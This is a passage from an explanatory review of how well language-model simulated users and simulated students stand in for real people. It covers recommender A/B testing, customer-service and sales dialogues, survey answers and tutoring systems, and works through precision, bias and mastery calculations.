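| Recall | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 62% |
| Rated films picked | about 7.5 | about 1.6 |
| Other films picked | 3 or 4 | 6 or 7 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 50% | 90% |

With two rated films, a recall of 0.78 means about 1.6 correct picks, and a precision of 0.21 means about a fifth of all picks are correct. These counts are approximate because the published scores appear to be averages over agents, so precision and accuracy imply slightly different numbers.

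At a ratio of 1:9, a program that rejected all 20 films would be right about 18 of them. Its accuracy would be 90%, compared with the agents' 62%, although it would never find a film anyone wanted. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most of the right answers are "no". Precision is more informative here. The agents' precision of 0.21 is low, but it is about twice the 0.10 that random picking would give. The test is a little unfair to the agents, because users might have enjoyed some of the films they never rated.

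Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in precision to hallucination, which they think leads agents to pick a set number of films. The counts suggest a simpler explanation. In every mix, the agents accepted about three quarters of the rated films and 30% to 40% of the others. The total number of picks fell from about 11 to about 8, but when unsuitable films greatly outnumber suitable ones, accepting a third of them is enough for wrong picks to outnumber correct ones.

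This habit would distort a comparison of recommenders. Suppose agents watch 75% of the films that suit them and 35% of those that do not, while real people watch only films that suit them. Out of every 100 films, a poor recommender offers 10 suitable ones and a good recommender offers 50. Real people would watch 10 films from the poor recommender and 50 from the good one, while the agents would watch 39 and 55. The agents would rank the recommenders correctly but shrink the gap between them from 40 films to 16. Agent4Rec's results are consistent with this, since its agents watched 31% of the films that a random recommender showed them.

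Later simulators do better on the same test but don't solve the problem. ContextSim, a 2026 system from some of SimUSER's designers, reached 71% accuracy at a ratio of 1:9. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.53, compared with 0.32 for Agent4Rec.

### Evidence that simulators can rank recommenders

The best evidence for simulated users concerns how they compare recommender systems. In Agent4Rec's exit interviews, the average satisfaction score was 2.93 out of 10 for random films, 3.42 for the most popular films, 3.80 for matrix factorisation, and 3.85 for LightGCN, which learns from the network of who rated what. Specialists would expect this order, and nobody had written it into the agents' prompts.

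There were no human satisfaction scores to compare with these, so we cannot tell whether 3.85 out of 10 is realistic. The ranking of the learned recommenders is also less certain, because LightGCN had the highest satisfaction but matrix factorisation produced more liked films per agent (6.07 against 5.73). *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) adds that average satisfaction can hide whether the agents' traits have their intended effects.

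Three systems from 2026 aim more directly at the work of A/B tests, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

A/B Agent's evidence comes from logged data. Its agents browse a mock film site with posters, open pages for details, and tire as they go. With each of three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the agents' click rates ranked five recommenders in the same order, from random films at the bottom to a learned system called DeepFM at the top. The agents also clicked on fewer films when DeepFM had trained on less data, 22% with half the data compared with 29% with all of it.

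The paper compares these results with columns headed "Real-World", which contain Recall and NDCG on held-out parts of the log. No live users took part. A match with an offline ranking shows that the agents respond sensibly to better recommendations, but it cannot show that they achieve their purpose of improving on the offline test.

ContextSim has stronger evidence because its designers compared it with live tests. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) give each agent a simulated daily life, with a timetable, places, moods and a budget, so that it opens the recommender at a particular moment for a particular reason. They also train the model to explain real users' past choices. To test whether the agents could reproduce the average number of pages visited, they took 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform and created an agent for each user from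 data recorded before the test. ContextSim's results correlated more closely with the real ones than those of earlier simulators did.

How strongly this result supports claims about contrasts depends on which figures were correlated. The researchers describe correlating outcomes across the tests, and a simulator can do well at that while choosing the wrong winner within each one. Suppose real users visit 3.0 and 3.2 pages under the two versions in one test, and 6.0 and 6.3 in another. A simulator that gives 3.3 and 3.1, then 6.4 and 6.1, gets both winners wrong. The rank correlation over the four figures is still 0.6, because the simulator gives higher figures for the test with the busier users.

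Bougie and colleagues also used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender that then went live. Users viewed 58.9% of the items, compared with 52.1% under the original settings, 53.5% under settings chosen by NDCG and 56.1% under those chosen with SimUSER. This is the most practical test of any simulator discussed here. The figures come from logs collected after deployment, so unless the company assigned users to the settings at random, other changes could explain part of the gain.

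Some of ContextSim's most striking results depend on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o rated its agents' behaviour on films 4.60 out of 5 for human likeness, against 3.04 for Agent4Rec. It also judged 84% of ContextSim's steps consistent with the agent's persona, against 29% for SimUSER. Five human evaluators who compared pairs of visits ranked the simulators broadly as GPT-4o did, which supports the first result. The second shows that an agent acts consistently with its persona, but the persona may not match the real person. When the researchers removed the training in explanations, consistency fell from 84% to 46%, while accuracy on the 1:1 taste test fell only from 82.4% to 81.2%.

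Of the three, only *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents on the same task. Its simulator tracks each simulated user's mental energy, emotional satisfaction, and how well the choices fit the user's self-image. 500 people and 500 agents browsed ten rounds of recommendations on the same interface. People clicked on 30.0% of items and agents on 29.6%. The simulator's click rate was 27.8% without its memory and 25.0% without both its memory and the user profile.

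Everyone saw recommendations from the same recommender, so the study compares only levels, such as the click rate. A program that clicked on 30% of items at random would have matched that rate exactly. The researchers say the result does not show whether PsyBer-Agent could rank recommenders in a live A/B test.

It also does not establish that the level will be right elsewhere. When PsyBer-Agent replayed film-rating logs, it made the recorded choice 27.5% of the time, and its click rate was off by 41 percentage points. It still did better than the four other simulators tested. In another test, its main score fell by 19% when simulated sessions lasted 50 steps instead of 20, and by 55% when they lasted 100.

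Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, advise using a single comparison of a person with an agent to find faults, since it is too little for statistical validation. Even a clear mismatch may not mean that the agent strayed from its persona. The persona or the task could have been vague, the model's output could have varied by chance, or the person could have interpreted the role unusually.

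### When a contrast can be right though both levels are wrong

A developer choosing between two recommenders can tolerate wrong levels if the contrast is right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out a condition for this, which Perkowski proposed in 2025. It treats each simulated result as a real result with errors added:

simulated outcome = real outcome + η + β + noise

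Here η is the simulator's error for a particular person, which is the same whichever version that person sees, and β is its error for a particular version. If the same agents try both versions, η cancels:

average simulated contrast = real contrast + (β for the new version − β for the old version)

The contrast is therefore right on average if the two values of β are equal, however large they are. Adding more agents reduces the noise but not the error caused by a difference between the two values.

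Suppose a new recommender raises the real click rate from 10% to 12%. Here is what four imperfect simulators might show:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| 15 points too high on both | 25% | 27% | +2 points |
| 2.5 times too high on both | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
| 15 points too high on the old version, 12 on the new | 25% | 24% | −1 point |
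| 1.5 points too high on the old version, 1 too low on the new | 11.5% | 11% | −0.5 points |

The simulator in the bottom row has by far the most accurate click rates, but it gives the wrong winner. The one that multiplies every click rate by 2.5 gives the right winner and the correct relative gain of 20%, but it overestimates the number of extra clicks the company would get by the same factor of 2.5.

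In A/B Agent, the click rate varied widely between language models, but the gain from replacing random films with DeepFM's recommendations was fairly stable. With random films, the click rate was 23% on GPT-4o, 9% on GPT-4o mini and 29% on Gemini. Switching to DeepFM raised it by 21, 20 and 25 points respectively. The gap between DeepFM and an older learned system was smaller and less consistent, at 8 points on GPT-4o, 2 on GPT-4o mini and 4 on Gemini. Agreement among models also doesn't show that people would behave the same way, because the models may share a bias.

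A simulator's errors often differ systematically between two versions of a recommender. In the earlier example of agents that accept a third of unsuitable films, the simulator overstates viewing by 29 films in 100 for the poor recommender but by only 5 for the good one, so it understates the difference between them by 24. Errors could also differ because a new version shows more products that the language model does not recognise, or depends on pictures that the agent cannot see.

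A less obvious cause is that the version of the recommender can change what kind of person the agent simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls this user drift. A language model fills in whatever its prompt leaves open. If the persona is only "a 30-year-old man", the model might play a rich man when shown a page of luxury watches and a poor man when shown a page of discount offers. The two groups would then differ in their shoppers as well as their recommenders, even though every agent started with the same description. The paper proposes adding the relevant attributes to the persona, such as the man's income in this example, but this only works for attributes the designer thinks of.

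The instructions given to the model create a similar difficulty. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* notes that if researchers hide the purpose of a test, as they would from human subjects, the model may miss the change they want to study. If they reveal it, the model may react too strongly to details of the set-up.

Developers also can't fix the contrast simply by making the agents more lifelike. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulations with social science experiments on real people. Realistic answers were a weak guide to whether a simulation reproduced the right effect, and choosing prompts for realism could make the estimated effect less accurate.

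The evidence is better for the direction of predicted effects than for their size. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues compared models' predictions with the results of a large set of social science experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. The GPT-6 models also overestimated effects in UserArena. If the exaggeration were constant, a developer could measure it on past A/B tests and correct for it. But UserArena's other simulators underestimated effects, so each simulator would need its own correction. A correction measured on small changes to a ranking also might not hold for a new kind of recommender.

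## Where simulated users depart from real ones

Simulated users' errors distort a comparison between two recommenders only if they differ from one recommender to the other, so it matters which errors simulated users make, and when. In most of the errors that researchers have measured, simulated users are too easy to please. Some of the most careful measurements come from customer service, sales and opinion surveys, so they are only indirect evidence about recommenders.

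### Active agents with lower standards

In Agent4Rec and SimUSER, one trait sets how much a simulated user browses, while others describe what the user likes. How much a user browses should not affect what they like. Someone with a free evening may look through more films than usual without starting to enjoy horror.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* tests whether simulated users' behavioral traits and preferences stay separate. The researchers took agents modelled on inactive users and changed only the activity trait, from low to high. Both versions ran on GPT-4o mini and browsed 20 films, four to a page, with the best matches first. "Good" matches came from the top of a recommender's ranking for the real user and "poor" ones from the bottom. The table shows the agents' average satisfaction out of 10, with the average number of pages viewed in brackets.

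| Films on the list | Agent4Rec, inactive | Agent4Rec, active | SimUSER, inactive | SimUSER, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 10 poor | 3.18 (1.0) | 7.44 (3.1) | 4.85 (4.4) | 7.12 (5.0) |
| 2 good, 18 poor | 3.06 (1.0) | 6.51 (3.9) | 3.89 (2.0) | 6.03 (5.0) |

An active simulated user in Agent4Rec with 18 poor matches was twice as satisfied as an inactive one with 10. By comparison, raising the conformity or diversity trait changed Agent4Rec's satisfaction score on films by less than 0.2. The pattern was similar for Amazon CDs. The researchers call this problem trait interference.

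An unrealistic mix of active and inactive agents distorts comparisons between recommenders as well as satisfaction levels. In Agent4Rec, replacing the worse recommendation list with the better one raised satisfaction by 0.93 points among active agents but only 0.12 among inactive ones. A developer who labelled more agents active would measure a larger benefit from the same improvement.

The researchers argue that the model accepts unsuitable films to keep browsing as instructed. As evidence, they found that active agents chose films less similar to their personas than inactive agents did on the same page. The model may also be following its prompt, because Agent4Rec's description of a highly active user includes putting up with bad recommendations. Longer browsing can't be the whole explanation, because SimUSER's active agents saw only half a page more of the better list and were still 2.3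 points more satisfied.

Real active users seem harder to please. In the MovieLens data, people who had rated more films tended to give lower ratings on average (Kendall's τ = −0.366). The correlation was also negative for Amazon CDs, but very weak (−0.069). These correlations don't establish that activity makes people stricter, since someone with 20 ratings may have rated only favourites, while someone with 800 has probably rated some bad films too.

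### A standard for each page

The same researchers propose a repair called a page-level quality anchor, which gives each agent a standard taken from the real person's history. The program finds the five categories, such as film genres, that the person has chosen most often. For each past session, it works out how many of the five an item belonged to on average. It then averages across sessions, giving each one 0.9 times the weight of the next more recent one. The result is the anchor, and the program compares every new page with it:

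page ratio = average number of favourite categories per item on the page / anchor

Suppose Nadia's films averaged 1.6 favourite genres in her latest session and 1.2 in the one before. Her anchor is (1.6 + 0.9 × 1.2) / 1.9 = 1.41. A page of four films with 2, 1, 1 and 0 favourite genres averages 1, so its ratio is 0.71. For MovieLens, the program labels a page "above" standard from a ratio of 1, "normal" from 0.7 and "below" under that, so this page is just normal. The label enters the prompt along with rules for leaving:

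- After a page above the standard, the agent views at least one more.
- After its first normal page it also views one more. From then on, its activity trait and tiredness influence the decision.
- If the very first page is below the standard, the agent gives the recommender one more chance.
- After two pages in a row below the standard, the agent leaves, however active it is.

With the anchor, inactive users in Agent4Rec stayed for more of the good pages, and active users in both systems saw fewer of the poor ones. Users' satisfaction also depended less on the activity trait. GPT-4o's rating of how human the sessions looked rose from 3.57 to 4.15 out of 5 for Agent4Rec on films and from 4.26 to 4.35 for SimUSER.

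None of this shows that real people leave at the same points as the agents, since neither dataset records when anyone stopped browsing. The standard comes from the person's history, but the designers chose the rules for applying it. The anchor also makes narrowing harder to study, because it treats anything outside five favourite categories as lower quality. An agent might therefore abandon a recommender that broadened its suggestions, even if the real person would have welcomed the change.

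### Accepting too much and naming the hits

Agents with unaltered traits are also too accepting. In Agent4Rec's taste test, they accepted about a third of the films that the real users had never rated. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated ratings with the real distribution on MovieLens and found that Agent4Rec and RecAgent gave too few low ratings. SimUSER, which has explicit pickiness labels, came closer to the real distribution.

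The bias also affects simulated users of conversational recommenders, which discuss tastes and suggest items in a chat. In *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Nair, Wu and Wang (2026) cite earlier work in which simulators accepted most suggestions while people rejected nearly half. In their own experiments, they compared simulated opinions of films with real Amazon reviews and measured variety with entropy, which is zero when all answers fall into one category and rises as they spread over more.

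Real reviews scored 1.28 for variety in the tone of opinions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored zero, which the researchers attribute to uniformly positive answers. But Llama 3.3 scored 1.36 before any tuning, so the problem depends on the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old, and newer models may behave differently.

When the simulators had to name films, they favoured well-known ones. Their choices were less varied than people's, with an entropy across genre, period and region of about 6.5 for the GPT models and 7.6 for Llama 3.3, compared with 10.1 for people. In a closed-loop simulation, this tendency could concentrate attention on a few hits even if real users would have chosen a wider range of films.

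The viewing history in the prompt was part of the cause, because simulators repeated titles from it. Nair and colleagues replaced the history with a short summary that named no films. They also had a language model criticise and rewrite the prompt over three rounds, aiming for the variety found in human answers. Entropy rose to 9.3.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because one rewritten prompt includes instructions to name films from at least four continents and several periods, and to prefer lesser-known prize-winners. Any model that follows these instructions will produce a varied list, but the list may not include the obscure films that the particular person being simulated would like. A study of narrowing that used such agents would partly measure the variety its designers had asked for.

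### Customers who are too helpful

The largest direct comparisons of simulated and real users use τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service assistants. A language model normally plays the customer, with instructions to do something like return an order or change a flight. Two research teams gave people the same instructions.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks. The same assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

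This may be because simulators and people converse differently. Simulators tended to supply details such as order numbers at the start, whereas people waited for the assistant to ask. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. People were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o more often suggested another approach.

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into a similarity score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some habits improved, but its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

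They also had GPT-5.1 and the participants fill in the same questionnaire about the same conversations. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, and it rated the assistant as much more human than the participants did. But it gave slightly lower ratings for whether the task had been completed. The higher overall ratings are a reason for caution about the exit interviews in which Agent4Rec's users score a recommender, since the model may rate the experience too highly whatever happened in the session.

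Simulated customers, though helpful, can make an assistant look either better or worse than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks, using GPT-4o as both the assistant and the simulated customer. The simulated customers were again too polite, using polite phrases in 39.2% of messages, compared with 19.9% for real people, and they asked about twice as many questions. On tasks where the assistant had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of American participants. On tasks where it had failed all five runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of them.

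Chance probably explains some of that second figure. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so repeating the simulated runs on those tasks would probably have produced some successes. Each level of difficulty also had only three tasks.

In a study of conversations, Seshadri and colleagues found that the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 18 to 34, the fit was worst for AAVE speakers and Indian participants. Dialect affects every message in a conversation, but it may matter much less when people only click. Still, a developer who checks a simulator against the average user would not notice that it represents some groups badly.

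### Customers who do not walk away

A paid participant told to return a pair of shoes won't give up halfway because it isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied customers who were free to lose interest. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI salesperson and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

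Chen studies decision fidelity, or how closely simulated users match real ones in becoming interested, hesitating and refusing when the choice has consequences. A simulator that sounds human can still fail to match these behaviours.

The main experiment used 374 of the conversations and tested 1,109 moments in them. At each moment, a Claude model received the real conversation so far and a demographic profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

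| | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Buyers resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

On average, the simulator made parents who never bought seem 0.40 steps too keen, compared with 0.09 steps for parents who did buy. In one case, the real parent wrote only that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked the price. The simulator did not exaggerate how often non-buyers were close to buying, as 4.3% of their messages were at the deciding stage in both the real and simulated conversations. It matched buyers less closely than the average suggests, because it also overstated how many of them were considering the offer.

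Chen calls this the disengagement deficit. The errors were nearly the same when a DeepSeek model played the parents, and the pattern also held when a DeepSeek model did the labelling. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real parents and 75% of simulated ones were considering the offer. After a neutral question, the two groups were almost equally likely to be considering it. An AI salesperson trained on these simulated parents would therefore learn to pitch too hard.

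An obvious remedy, telling the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or silent, shifted the average error from +0.40 to +0.10 for non-buyers and from +0.09 to −0.19 for buyers. The gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to disengage but could not distinguish which customers it should portray as disengaged.

Even a perfect simulator might fail that test, because the test groups parents by whether they eventually bought, which nobody knew at the time. Suppose ten parents have had identical conversations so far. Five now reply that they are busy and never buy, and the other five ask the price and later buy. Given only the conversation so far, a perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time. Its replies would look too keen compared with the non-buyers' and too reluctant compared with the buyers', which is the pattern that the permission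 produced.

The permission may have worked better than Chen acknowledges, because buyers made up about half of the tested conversations but only 28% of the whole set. Weighting the results by that real mix reduces the average error from about 0.31 steps to 0.02. The original simulator's error is harder to attribute to the sample, since that simulator overstated interest in both groups.

This evidence all concerns sales dialogue, not recommendation feeds. A parent who wants to leave has to put off a persistent salesperson, and may do so indirectly to avoid seeming rude, whereas a user can leave a feed without saying anything. Simulated users of a recommender may even make the opposite error and leave too early. Bougie and colleagues found that people viewed an average of 5.3 pages in recorded shopping sessions, while Agent4Rec's simulated users viewed 4.0 and SimUSER's 4.6. The matchmaking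 study supports a general worry about how language models portray people who lose interest, but a developer cannot use it to predict how long simulated users will stay with a recommender.

### Errors that simulators share

Running several language models and trusting the results on which they agree won't catch these errors if the models make the same mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how often they do, using 60 questions from international opinion surveys and the real answers from 12 countries. Six models from four families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, answered as randomly chosen residents of each country.

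The six models shared 58% of the total variation in their errors, and 65% of that shared variation was the same in every country. This part cancels out in a comparison between two countries.

Cancelling shared errors helped only a little. The average error was 20 percentage points for estimates of individual countries and 17 for differences between countries. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes the error they share, but combines the other errors the models made about each.

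Zerhoudi also tested whether disagreement among the models could indicate a bad estimate. For contrasts, the models disagreed more about an estimate that was clearly off by more than 10 points than about one that was clearly within 10 points 87% of the time. For levels, the figure was 71%. Disagreement works less well for levels because it can't reveal an error that every model makes.

The warning helps in deciding what to check first, but estimates it doesn't flag can still be wrong. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of contrasts with the most disagreement, the share of wrong estimates among the remaining clear-cut cases fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Correcting the estimates with human data helped more. Measuring the models' error on each question in seven countries and subtracting it from their estimates for the other five cut the average error in levels from 19.4 points to 12.9.

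These are one-off survey answers, with no browsing, memory or decision to leave. There is no comparable measurement here for recommenders, so applying these findings to them is an inference. Models trained on similar text, and trained to be helpful in similar ways, could plausibly share errors when they simulate viewers or shoppers too. If so, agreement among them, as in the A/B Agent study, is weaker evidence than it appears.

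This cancellation of errors carries over less easily to recommenders, because models that err similarly about different countries may not err similarly about different recommenders. Zerhoudi did examine one interactive case, conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. Every simulator overstated the engagement of the person being persuaded. The errors were again smaller for contrasts, but they were so uniform that Zerhoudi could not test whether disagreement between simulators warns of error.

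### Training on what people did

Nearly all the simulators so far were general-purpose assistants prompted to act as customers. Their developers had trained them to be helpful, patient and responsive, which real customers often are not. The natural solution is to train the simulator on data from real customers instead.

AlignUSER, which Bougie and colleagues built on the small model Qwen3-8B, does this in two ways. The model first learns how the site works, by reading a page and an action and predicting the page that follows. It then learns from recorded human choices:

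1. At each step of a real session, the model proposes three actions that it finds plausible but the person did not take.
2. The system carries out each alternative to see where it leads.
3. A language model writes an explanation of why the person's actual choice suited their persona and situation better.
4. The simulator trains to produce that explanation, followed by the person's choice.

The researchers tested AlignUSER on OPeRA, a collection of online shopping sessions with surveys of the shoppers and their stated reasons for what they did. AlignUSER predicted the exact next action 51.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for SimUSER and 21.5% for GPT-4.1 with a prompt. Without the comparisons, its accuracy fell to 37.3%. The full version's sessions averaged 5.1 pages, close to the 5.3 of real shoppers. Its purchase rate differed from the real one by 2.5 percentage points, compared with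 9.9 for SimUSER.

These gains are large, but they concern the behaviour of one group of shoppers. They did not reappear in UserArena, where AlignUSER used a smaller model trained on another platform's records and reproduced almost none of the effect of a real A/B test. A simulator trained on human behaviour can therefore still fail to respond to a change in the recommender.

AlignUSER learns from what people did on existing pages, and its designers warn that it may extrapolate poorly to situations people rarely reached. A new recommender creates such situations. The explanations for people's choices are also guesses generated by the language model. Because the prompt presents the person's choice as the better one, the model will generate a good reason even for an accidental click.

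In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to remove bad examples before training. They turned records from eight datasets, covering films, books, news and other items, into scenes that each contain a person's history, a list of items and the item the person chose. For each scene, a strong model and a weak one each wrote ten accounts of how the person might have decided. They kept scenes where the strong model's accounts led to more confident predictions than the weak model's, and discarded a scene as noise if none of the accounts led to the real choice. They used the roughly 10,000 remaining scenes to train Llama-3.2-3B, first to imitate accounts that led to the right item and then to prefer them to accounts that led to a wrong one.

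The test was to pick the chosen item from a list of five, where guessing gives 20%.

| | Lists the researchers constructed | Lists that real readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a prompt | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Most public datasets record what a person chose but not what else was on the screen, so Wei and colleagues filled the lists with random items and items similar to the person's past choices. A model can do well on such lists partly by learning to recognise the filler items. Only the news dataset, MIND, recorded what people were actually shown. On MIND, the trained model improved by 14 points instead of 32, and did no better than a much larger model that had not been trained on the task. News choices may also be harder to predict, so the artificial lists may not fully explain the smaller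 improvement.

Discarding the scenes that no account could explain removes accidental clicks, but it also removes out-of-character choices, which people do sometimes make. The trained simulator was more accurate when its account included an interest in a theme than when it included boredom. A simulator that handles settled tastes better than restlessness could make people seem more predictable than they are, which would matter in any study of narrowing.

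Specialised training does not always help either. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. These models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 out of 100, below the best general-purpose models, and the assistant succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour.

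*Mirroring Users* also trains its simulator to choose an item from every list, so the simulator can't reject all the items or leave. These are among the behaviours that simulated users most need to learn, but Wei and colleagues did not model them because public data on them is scarce.

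## Simulated students

A simulated student has to reproduce what a real student doesn't know, the mistakes that follow, and how both change with study, whereas a simulated customer has to reproduce what someone likes. One more heist film probably leaves a viewer's tastes much the same, but a lesson has failed if the student learns nothing from it.

Developers want simulated students because learning apps also have recommenders, which choose a pupil's next exercise or plan a sequence of topics, called a learning path. A shop can judge its recommender by a few weeks of sales, but a school needs to know what pupils can do months or years later.

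The case for simulation is stronger in education than in shopping. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSchool*, compare their simulator to a wind tunnel, because a bad teaching method can permanently shape a child's learning habits. Jiang and Zhang (2025) write in *Student Development Agent* that long, large trials are often impractical, and that some studies have already found AI tools harming students' ability to manage their own learning. Xiao and Shen (2026) point out in *Personality-Driven Student Agent-Based Modeling in Mathematics Education* that a researcher cannot teach the same pupil the same topic twice to compare two methods.

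Jiang and Zhang call simulation "risk-free". Running a simulation puts no pupils at risk, but if a harmful method looks safe in simulation, it may then harm real pupils.

### From films to exercises

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent4Edu*, adapted the usual profile, memory and actions to exercises. Their data are 18,045 answers by 500 Chinese high-school students to maths and physics exercises. Each profile records how many exercises the student has tried, how many topics they cover, which topics the student practises most and the share of right answers. It also includes an estimate of ability from item response theory, a standard method in testing. In its simplest version,

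chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals the exercise's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance.

The agent's short-term memory holds the last five answers. As in RecAgent, an older answer enters long-term memory only after enough similar ones have reinforced it, here about five. Long-term memory also holds a running summary and a statistical model's estimate of how well the student knows each topic. To imitate forgetting, the program drops an answer when 1 / (1 + e^−(exercises since then)) exceeds 0.99, which happens after five exercises. Taken literally, these settings discard answers almost as soon as they qualify for long-term memory, so the agent probably relies mostly on the summary and the topic estimates.

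The agent can refuse an exercise as too hard, which counts as a wrong answer. Otherwise it names the topic, sketches a solution, writes an answer and predicts whether that answer is right. During training, the program compares this prediction with the real student's result and prompts the agent to reflect on any mismatch. It also corrects the agent for naming the wrong topic. This keeps the agent from misunderstanding the exercise, even though real students often do.

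*EduAgent* (Xu, Zhang and Qin, 2024) simulates a student watching a lecture. Xu, Zhang and Qin recorded 310 students, each watching a five-minute talk on machine learning and then taking a quiz. The simulated student goes through the talk slide by slide. For each sentence, the model outputs where on the slide the student looks, where the mouse moves, and six scores for states such as confusion and curiosity. It then answers the quiz questions about that slide. After each slide, the program replaces the simulated behaviour in memory with the real student's, so errors don't build up over the lecture as they would if the agent ran on its own.

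Edu-Theater, from several of Agent4Edu's designers, drops the idea of one agent per student. In *Edu-Theater* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues have the model play a teacher who predicts how each student will answer:

1. The program sorts students with similar records into about 15 classes.
2. The teacher agent looks up past answers on a broad set of exercises and summarises what each class knows.
3. For each student, it looks up 15 to 20 more past answers, choosing exercises where its own estimate of the student's knowledge is most doubtful.
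4. It uses the class summary and the student's answers to predict responses to new exercises.

Step 3 scores doubt about a topic as |m − t| + m(1 − m), where t is the teacher agent's estimate of the student's mastery and m is a statistical model's estimate. If t is 0.8 and m is 0.5 for fractions, the score is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If both are 0.9 for angles, the score is 0.09, so the teacher agent looks up an answer on fractions. This design doesn't require the teacher agent to imitate ignorance, since a teacher can know the material and still predict who will get it wrong. But it predicts answers from past records and doesn't simulate how a student would respond to new teaching.

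### A wrong answer, feedback and a second try

AgentSchool does model that response. It treats learning as a change of state, and stores the state outside the language model. Each simulated pupil has a topic map with a mastery score from 0 to 1 for each topic, a memory, a set of reasoning methods and a list of misconceptions. Each entry in that list contains the topic, what the pupil believes, the correct idea, the evidence for the misconception, and its persistence from 0 to 1.

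Take an invented pupil, Yusuf, who is learning to add fractions.

| Step | What Yusuf does or hears | What the program stores |
|---|---|---|
| First try | Works out 1/2 + 1/3 and writes 2/5 | Mastery 0.30; belief "add the tops and add the bottoms", persistence 0.9 |
| Feedback | The teacher agent asks how the total can be less than the 1/2 he started with | The exchange, in memory; mastery 0.50; persistence 0.6 |
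| Second try | Writes 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/6 | A new misconception: he changes the bottoms but leaves the tops alone |
| New exercise | Works out 1/4 + 1/5 and writes 2/9 | The old belief, still active |

AgentSchool updates mastery with the formula

new mastery = old mastery + α × quality of teaching × uptake − β × forgetting + γ × support

where α, β and γ vary from pupil to pupil. With α = 0.3, quality 0.8, uptake 0.5, β = 0.1, forgetting 0.2, γ = 0.2 and support 0.5, Yusuf's mastery rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.50.

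Yusuf makes a new mistake in the second answer and repeats the old one when the numbers change. Agent4Edu could not show this because it assumes that a student submits each exercise only once.

However, the stored state only partly controls the language model. The model writes the pupil's reply, and the program infers uptake from that reply. If the model makes Yusuf sound as if he has understood everything, the program might set uptake to 1 instead of 0.5, and his mastery would rise to 0.62.

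Ye and colleagues tested AgentSchool on a simulated geography lesson, with five language models, three kinds of teacher and two kinds of pupil. The simpler, role-played pupils ended with exactly two misconceptions in every condition. AgentSchool's pupils varied more, but much of the variation came from the choice of language model. After the same scripted lesson, the program detected 44 misconceptions with GPT-5, 12 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

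The best teacher also depended on the model, so a school using AgentSchool to choose a teaching method could get a different answer with a different model. The simulated pupils' average mastery was highest under the adaptive teacher agent with two models, under the fixed script with two and under an older teacher agent with one. Ye and colleagues describe the results as diagnostic and say they have not calibrated the measures against long-term classroom data.

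### Acting as someone who does not know

A language model that can add fractions may have to simulate a pupil who can't. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox. A model cannot "unknow" what it learned in training, so a prompt to play a weak pupil may produce an expert's reasoning with a mistake added at the end.

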